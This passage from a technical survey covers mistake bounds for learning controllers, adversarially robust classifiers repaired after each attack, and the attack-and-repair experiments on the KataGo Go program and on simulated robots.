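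The general theorems give far larger bounds for the same trailer. The 2021 paper also bounds the state, with a limit that grows exponentially with γD. For the trailer, with γ = 1, that limit is about 35,000 dm, or 3.5 km. With ρ = 1/3, the controllers may make 11 mistakes bringing the trailer back from there, and there are at most 61 stretches, so the bound is 671 mistakes. If the engineers use the exact limit of 6 dm and the fact that the midpoint moves at most 5, the proof gives 31 stretches with two mistakes each, or 62 mistakes. The general bound shows that the mistakes end, but it is a poor estimate of how many there will be.

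Ho and colleagues also worked through a version in which the strength of the steering is unknown. Their bound grows with the square of the size of the parameter set, because the number of stretches and M each grow in proportion to that size. M does so because the largest possible offset grows exponentially with the size, while the controllers shrink the offset by a constant factor in each step.

### Testing first

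Ho shows that first running tests to measure a and then freezing the estimate, as many teams would, is worse for the trailer. If the controller nudges the trailer 1 dm as a test before it has any information, a bump in the same direction doubles the offset to 2 dm, and the unknown a then acts on the full 2 dm. This raises the worst case from 6 to 11 dm.

Freezing the estimate also raises the worst case to at least 11 dm. If the test nudges never exceed 1 dm while the trailer is on the line, the worst case has no limit. Bumps can cancel every nudge, so the trailer never leaves the line and the tests reveal nothing about a. The team then freezes an estimate that may be off by 5, and the next bump starts a swing that grows at every step. Assuming the most favorable value of a does not help either, because once a is known, the best worst-case offset is 1 dm whatever its value.

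These results assume that a controller is judged by its single worst offset and that disturbances react to the controller. Ho notes that when the penalty adds up over time, the best policy may include tests. Bumps in a real road also aren't chosen to hide the value of a, so ordinary tests would usually reveal it. But a test programme's conclusions hold in the worst case only if its nudges are larger than the disturbances.

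### Mistakes that become rare but never stop

Like the regret bounds for a list of candidates, much of the research on learning to control shows that the learner's average loss per step approaches that of a controller that knew the system. Even if the share of steps with a mistake tends to zero, the number of mistakes may be infinite. Suppose the trailer swings too far at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. After 1,048,576 steps it has swung too far 21 times, on about 0.002% of steps, and that share keeps falling. But the mistakes never stop, and the falling share doesn't limit how bad they can be.

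Ho constructs a controller of this kind. It follows the midpoint rule but adds a test nudge at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, each larger than the last. Apart from a fixed number of early mistakes, each nudge causes at most three mistakes, so the total grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But the offset eventually exceeds any limit.

The midpoint rule can also make no mistakes while using the wrong value for a. Suppose a is 6, the rule uses 5, and a bump pushes the trailer 1/6 dm off the line. Without steering, the offset would grow to 1 dm. The correction removes 5/6 dm, which leaves 1/6 dm again. If no further bumps come, the trailer stays at that offset forever, and the data never rule out any value of a from 0 to 10. Over 10,000 steps the offsets add up to about 1,667 dm, while a controller using the correct value of a would have removed the offset in one step. If a later bump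 exposes the error, any mistakes that follow still count toward the limit of three.

### The cartpole experiment

Ho and colleagues tested their method on a simulated cartpole, a cart that moves along a track with a pole hinged to it. The controller had to swing the pole up from hanging and balance it, which is much harder than the usual benchmark, where the pole starts upright. The cart had to stay within a limited stretch of track and below a maximum acceleration, the measurements were noisy, and the controller could not restart after a failure.

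The experiments covered 900 settings with different masses, lengths and friction values, using the same tuning throughout. The controllers combined a standard linear controller near the upright position, a rule that pumps energy into the swing, and a safety filter for the limits. The baseline was the same controllers given the true parameters.

| Time | Swing-ups completed with true parameters | Swing-ups completed while learning |
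|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 0% | 0% |
| 6 s | 40% | 20% |
| 12 s | 99% | 80% |
| 30 s | 100% | 95% |
| 50 s | 100% | 100% |

The learning controller succeeded in every setting within 50 seconds. After 12 seconds, about 180 of the 900 runs were unfinished, against about nine with the true parameters, which is a larger gap than Ho and colleagues suggest when they call it only marginally slower. The experiment is good evidence that the method can work on a nonlinear system with a hard specification. It provides little evidence about the mistake bound, because the figures measure how long the swing-up took and not how many steps violated a specification.

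### Where the guarantee can fail

**Every candidate needs a robust controller**, including candidates that are false. Ho and colleagues argue that this is a mild condition, since the task is hopeless if no controller works even when the system is known. But suppose the engineers don't know the strength of the trailer's steering and allow any value from −1 to 1. No controller works at strength 0, so the theorem doesn't apply, even if the real strength is 0.8. Excluding only the values near 0 makes the theorem apply but leaves a large bound on mistakes. At a strength of 0.01, the controller tolerates about a hundredth of the error in the strength that it tolerates at a strength of 1, and the bound grows roughly a hundredfold.

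The specification must also be achievable. If the engineers require an offset of at most 0.9 dm, bumps of 1 dm can cause mistakes forever, even when a is known. Ho and colleagues point out that designing a robust controller can be NP-hard for more complicated systems.

**The algorithm can rule out the true value of a if a disturbance exceeds the assumed limit.** Suppose a is 7, the trailer is 1 dm off the line, and a bump pushes it by −2 dm, although the engineers assumed pushes of at most 1 dm. The trailer lands exactly on the line, and the algorithm wrongly concludes that a lies between 4 and 6. If an ordinary bump then moves the trailer by 1 dm and no more bumps follow, the next offset is 2 dm, which leaves 6 as the only consistent value. One step later, the algorithm has no values left to choose from.

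The engineers can assume a higher limit, but doubling it doubles the guaranteed offset from 6 to 12 dm. Ho and colleagues also allow the limit to be an unknown parameter within a known range. The algorithm can then raise its estimate of the limit when the data require it, as long as the controllers work for the highest value in the range.

**The family must contain the true system, and that system must not change.** If the trailer's load shifts, the parameter a may change while the car is reversing. If a could take any value from 0 to 10 at each step, no controller could keep the trailer near the line, because for every steering correction, one end of the range makes the next offset at least five times the current one. Ho shows that a controller can keep the offset bounded despite such changes only if the range is shorter than 2, in which case it doesn't need to learn a.

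A guarantee for a changing system with a wide range of possible parameters must therefore restrict the changes. *Online Stabilization of Unknown Linear Time-Varying Systems* (2023) studies this problem. When the parameters change, old measurements may no longer apply, so the consistent sets are no longer nested, and the algorithm must chase convex sets that can move away from it. Ho, Yu and Wierman also extended the 2021 method to networks of connected systems, and other researchers applied it to voltage control in power grids with unknown layouts.

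The exact answer for the trailer covers only one parameter and one offset. For a system with n state variables and unknown coefficients between −Δ and Δ, Ho conjectures that the worst deviation grows like Δⁿ, because an adversary can force roughly one large swing in each direction. With Δ = 5, three variables would mean a deviation on the order of 125 times the largest push. If that is right, better parameter choices can't prevent such swings, and the engineers would have to narrow the coefficients' range on a test bench before the first drive.

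## Classifiers repaired after each successful attack

Someone who wants cars to run a stop sign can study the program that reads the signs and try stickers until one fools it, whereas the bumps that push a trailer off its line don't depend on how its controller works. The sign-reading program is a *classifier*, which takes an image and outputs 1 for a stop sign and 0 for anything else. The *perturbation set* of a clean image is the set of all altered versions the attacker can produce.

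Most defences assume that the defender knows this set, for example that no pixel changes by more than a fixed amount. Real attackers may use any alteration that a person would overlook, and nobody can write down the set of all such alterations. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies what a defender can guarantee without knowing the set. In its setting, clean images come from a fixed distribution, and some classifier in the class gives the right output on every clean image and on everything in that image's perturbation set. The learner has one of three kinds of contact with the attacker.

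1. A *perfect attack oracle* takes a classifier and a clean image with its label. It returns an altered version that the classifier gets wrong, or confirms that there is none.
2. An *imperfect attacker* is a particular attack program, which may miss alterations that would work. The learner can practise against it before releasing the classifier.
3. A *live attacker* attacks the released classifier. After each success, the learner sees the altered image and its true label and can repair the classifier.

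### Successful attacks as mistakes

A live attacker can succeed at most d times against a learner that uses the standard optimal algorithm, where d is the Littlestone dimension of the class. Each successful attack makes the classifier give the wrong output on an altered image. The true classifier gets that image right, because it is right on the whole perturbation set, so the attack counts as an ordinary mistake in Littlestone's game. The algorithm makes at most d such mistakes.

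This bound doesn't depend on the perturbation sets or on the attacker's method. If the attacker switches from stickers to projected light, the earlier successes still count toward d, as long as some classifier in the class withstands both methods.

The mistake bound limits the number of successful attacks only if the learner repairs the classifier after each one. If a manufacturer updates its cars once a month, an attacker can use the same sticker all month. With at most ten repairs and 1,000 successful attacks before each, up to 10,000 attacks may succeed.

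With a perfect oracle, the learner can make its repairs before release. Montasser and colleagues' CycleRobust procedure goes through the clean training images, requests an attack on each and repairs the classifier after every success. It repeats this until a full pass produces no successful attack. Every pass except the last includes a repair, and the learner makes at most d repairs, so there are at most d + 1 passes. With d = 10 and 5,000 images, the learner makes at most 55,000 requests.

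The classifier must also withstand attacks on new images. It depends only on the training images whose attacks led to repairs, of which there are at most ten. The procedure would have produced the same classifier without the other 4,990 or more images, so they serve as a test that the classifier has passed. With high probability, the share of new images that an attacker can exploit is at most of order d divided by the number of training images.

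Montasser and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs a number of training images that depends on the VC dimension and a related measure instead of d. The proven number of oracle requests is exponential in those two measures, so the algorithm uses fewer images but far more attacks.

With an imperfect attacker, the guarantee is weaker. The learner keeps repairing the classifier until one version withstands a long run of attacks. With d = 10, there are at most 11 versions. If the learner stops after about 700 failed attacks in a row, then with 99% confidence this attacker will succeed on at most 1% of new images. The process takes at most about 7,700 attack attempts. As with Angluin's random tests, the guarantee applies only to the source of the tests, which here is this attacker, and a stronger attack program may still break the classifier easily.

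All these bounds assume that the class contains a classifier that withstands every attack. If it doesn't, a weighted vote trained with a perfect oracle can still achieve an error close to twice that of the best classifier in the class. Montasser and colleagues left open the corresponding question for live attackers.

### Threshold dimension

An attacker can also guarantee a number of successes that depends on the threshold dimension, which helps to bound the eluder dimension. The threshold dimension is the largest k for which there are inputs x₁, …, x_k and candidates h₁, …, h_k such that hᵢ outputs 1 on xⱼ exactly when j ≤ i. In other words, it is the length of the longest sequence of inputs for which the class contains a cutoff after each input.

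Suppose a classifier has to tell whether a traffic lamp is lit. Brightness has 129 levels, from 1 for fully lit to 129 for dark, and clean images show only these two extremes, equally often. The attacker can use film to dim a lit lamp to any level up to a hidden cutoff, and a torch to brighten a dark lamp to any level numbered above the cutoff. The learner cannot infer which of the 128 possible cutoffs is right from clean images, however many it has.

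Suppose the attacker picks the cutoff at random. If the classifier's cutoff comes too early, the classifier calls some dimmed lamps dark, and the attacker succeeds whenever a lit lamp comes up. If the cutoff comes too late, the attacker succeeds whenever a dark lamp comes up. A classifier with the wrong cutoff therefore loses about half of all rounds. In each round the learner finds out at most whether the true cutoff lies on a given side of its own, so it needs about seven rounds to find the true cutoff. About half of those rounds are successful attacks.

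Montasser and colleagues prove a lower bound of ½ log₂(k − 1) successful attacks for any class with threshold dimension k. For the lamp this is 3.5, so the attacker can succeed at least four times. The lamp's Littlestone dimension is 7, so the upper bound is seven.

The same construction shows that a learner with a perfect oracle needs at least ½ log₂(k − 1) requests. When the Littlestone dimension is infinite, so is the threshold dimension, and no fixed number of requests is enough. A class is therefore robustly learnable from a perfect oracle exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. If the defender knows the perturbation sets, a finite VC dimension is enough. Safe speed limits on a continuous scale have VC dimension 1 and infinite Littlestone dimension, so a defender can learn them robustly if it knows the perturbation sets, but not from a perfect oracle alone.

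### How wide the gap is

For a general class, the two bounds on successful attacks can be far apart. The threshold dimension is at least log₂ d, rounded down, but it may be no larger than that. If d is 1,048,576, the upper bound is 1,048,576 successful attacks, while the lower bound may be only three. Montasser and colleagues call this a possible exponential gap, though their general bounds allow an even larger one. They also asked whether extra clean images could reduce the number of successful attacks for some classes.

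No published proof seems to have closed the gap, but for a live attacker, a mistake tree can replace the thresholds. Take a complete mistake tree of depth d and follow the branch for 1 at the top input and the branch for 0 at the next. These two inputs are the only clean images, and they come up equally often. The attacker draws a random path through the d − 2 levels below and treats each input on it as an altered version of the clean image with the same label. Some candidate labels all of these images correctly. The attacker then works down the path, waiting at each input for the matching clean image.

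The learner could otherwise guess the next label by noticing which clean images the attacker leaves alone, so the attacker uses only one in a thousand of its opportunities, chosen at random. The learner then has almost no information about each label and gets about half of them wrong. Every class therefore has a case in which about d/2 attacks succeed, even when the learner knows the exact distribution of clean images. With d = 1,048,576, that is about 524,000 successes instead of three.

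This argument needs an attacker with a memory, which real attackers have. It doesn't apply to the perfect oracle, where the learner chooses the image to attack and also learns something when the oracle finds no attack.

### A mistake tree for altered inputs

A defender who knows the perturbation sets may suffer fewer successful attacks. Ashkezari (2026), in *Robust Online Learning*, found the exact number of successful attacks for a game in which the adversary also chooses the clean images. In each round, the adversary shows an altered image and the learner predicts its label. The adversary then reveals a clean image that the altered one could have come from, together with its label. At least one candidate must be correct in every round, meaning that it gives the revealed label to everything in the clean image's perturbation set.

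Ashkezari's *adversarial Littlestone tree* has a pair of clean images at each branching point instead of a single input. Their perturbation sets must overlap, so at least one altered image could have come from either. The 0 branch gives label 0 to the first image and its whole perturbation set, and the 1 branch gives label 1 to the second image and its whole perturbation set. The labels along every path must agree with some candidate. The depth of the deepest complete tree equals the optimal mistake bound. It is the number of times the adversary can show an ambiguous image and then claim that it came from the clean image whose label the learner did not predict.

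Suppose there are 20 sign designs and any combination of them may mean "stop". The ordinary Littlestone dimension is 20. If the attacker can make designs 1 and 2 look like each other, and the same for 3 and 4, and so on, the true classifier has to give both designs in a pair the same label. One mistake then reveals the label of both designs, so the new dimension is 10.

The new dimension can't exceed the ordinary one, because writing the shared altered image at each branching point gives an ordinary mistake tree. Sometimes knowing the perturbation sets doesn't help at all. Suppose an adversary can shift a car's speed reading by up to 1 km/h and shows a reading of 64 km/h. The reading could come from a safe drive at 63, which puts the safe limit at 64 or more, or from a slide at 65, which puts it below 64. The adversary can therefore keep halving the range of possible limits forever, as it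 could without tampering.

The upper bound needs an extra step because an altered image may have many possible originals. Ashkezari first solves a game with only two possible original images, using a version of the standard optimal algorithm. For a general image, the learner then compares every possible original with label 0 against every possible original with label 1. If one of them wins all its comparisons, the learner predicts its label. When the prediction is wrong, the true original must have lost at least one comparison, which is a mistake in the two-image game. The learner therefore can't make more mistakes than in that game.

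If the learner knows only that the true perturbation sets belong to one of N families, it can run one copy of the algorithm for each family and take a majority vote. It removes every copy that errs, and when none is left it starts again with all of them. The learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes in each phase. The copy with the right family errs at most L times, where L is its adversarial dimension, so the total is at most (L + 1) log₂ N. For the 20 signs with N = 4, this bound is 22, which is worse than the 20 the learner could guarantee by ignoring the perturbation sets. The method is useful when the ordinary dimension is far larger than L, or infinite.

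Ashkezari leaves two cases open. In the first, the learner knows nothing about the perturbation sets and has only an oracle. In the second, the learner never sees the clean image, which is more realistic for a car because its camera records a sign with the sticker already on it.

### Nine rounds with a Go program

Nobody can compute a useful Littlestone dimension for a large neural network, but engineers can run the repair loop and observe the results. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) did this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* with KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. KataGo learns mainly by playing against itself. It chooses each move with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. The length of the search is measured in *visits*, and at 64 visits per move KataGo already plays better than humans.

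Wang and colleagues had earlier trained an adversary that beat KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits, although amateurs can beat the adversary. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo could escape by capturing the small group first, but it doesn't detect the danger in time.

Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and repair. In each round, they first trained KataGo, which played the latest adversary in 18% of the games and itself in the rest. They then trained the adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. KataGo's training data included the games from all earlier rounds.

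The repairs worked against the attacks that prompted them. At 256 visits, KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against each adversary it trained on. After the ninth repair, it lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the earlier adversaries. But three new adversaries still beat it. One was the ninth in the series, trained after the last repair, and the other two had no access to the intermediate versions of KataGo. The table shows their results against the final version.

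| Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Ninth in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| New, from an early version of Wang's adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| New, from an early version of Wang's adversary | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| New, from Wang's finished adversary | 512 | 91% | 9% |
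| New, from Wang's finished adversary | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

All of these adversaries still won by capturing a ring, but they varied its size and position and the shape of the group inside it. The repairs also made KataGo somewhat weaker overall. The original version beat the final one in 66% of games at 4,096 visits.

The nine repairs took 282 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor), and the nine adversaries took 5,114, or 18 times as much. Training the original KataGo network had taken about 21,700. Another 100 rounds at the same average compute per round would take about 60,000 GPU-days, nearly three times as much as the original network.

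KataGo's developer had been running a slower version of the same loop since December 2022 by adding ring positions to the program's training. Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary that won 65% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 version. After the developer added positions from those games, the adversary's win rate fell to 3% against the May 2024 version. A new adversary, built by training an older one for only 293 more GPU-days, then beat that version in 75% of games. Another adversary found a weakness unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games at 512 visits. After the developer added positions from it too, it won none of 200.

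### Why the attacks kept working

There are at least three possible explanations. KataGo's network may belong to a class with a very large Littlestone dimension, its training procedure may learn very inefficiently, or nine rounds may be too few.

As with learned world models, the dimension is finite but may be too large for the bound to be useful. The halving bound for a network with only ten million weights was 160 million mistakes. Each round also includes many counterexamples. Judging from the training settings, KataGo probably saw millions of positions from games against adversaries during the nine rounds, which is still far fewer corrections than such a bound allows.

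There is better evidence that a more efficient learner is possible. Tseng and colleagues judge that a human who knows how to beat one ring attack would almost certainly know how to beat them all. If so, a person would need only one correction, while KataGo had to learn each variation separately. But a person doesn't start from KataGo's class of functions, so this doesn't show whether KataGo learned slowly because of its class or its training. The class could contain a function that plays rings correctly and still be too rich for any learner to find that function quickly.

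One experiment did change the class. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer had suggested that this was why it misjudged large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached about the level of the best human players. An adversary adapted to it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again using rings. The original adversary, which had never played against it, won 2.5% at 512 visits. The convolutional design is therefore not the only cause of the weakness.

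*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested ResTNet, a hybrid of the two designs, against the ring adversary, with a similar result. According to Tseng and colleagues, ResTNet was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes these weaknesses, because a program that always meets an opponent with its own blind spots is unlikely to explore them. This is plausible, but their experiments changed the architecture and the mix of opponents without replacing self-play. Testing the explanation would require training the same network by another method, such as one that maintains a varied population of opponents, and attacking it with the same budget.

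The results rule out forgetting as the main cause, since the final version of KataGo still beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. But KataGo falls short of the learners in the theory. It rarely reached a 100% win rate even against the adversary it was training on, and in the first round its progress stalled after about a quarter of the training time.

The hardest question to decide is whether nine rounds were too few. If the loop were close to its end, new attacks should become steadily harder to find, but there are signs of this only at high visit counts. After 500 GPU-days, one of the new adversaries was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits, sooner than Wang's adversary had learned to beat the unrepaired KataGo. At 4,096 visits, it won only 4%, whereas Wang's adversary had won 97%. That drop suggests progress, although the ninth adversary in the series won 59% at the same visit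 count.

A repaired model may also survive an attack because the attacker was weak. In rounds 5, 6 and 8, the new adversary did poorly against the version of KataGo it trained on, but the ninth adversary later beat those three versions as well. An engineer could have wrongly concluded from the earlier failures that the loop was nearly over. Tseng and colleagues think that the earlier adversaries probably got stuck on the first strategy that partly worked.

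The experiment also differs from the live-attacker game because the adversary played a frozen copy of KataGo throughout each attack and could win thousands of games before the next repair. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that change while the attacker is still learning, which would bring the system closer to the game with the bound, although KataGo's training would still have no proven mistake bound.

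*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) runs a related loop on simulated robots, with five attackers against one defender for eight generations. Both sides are coding agents, which write and revise programs. One system is driving software on a 60-metre stretch of clear road, and the other is a humanoid robot that has to walk three metres. Some repairs held and some attacks kept succeeding, but there was only one run for each robot, so the pattern may not repeat. In generations 5 and 6 of the humanoid run, the attackers targeted the new defence itself. A mistake bound assumes that the class and the true system stay the same throughout. When each repair adds code that the attacker can also target, neither stays the same, and earlier successful attacks no longer count against a fixed total.
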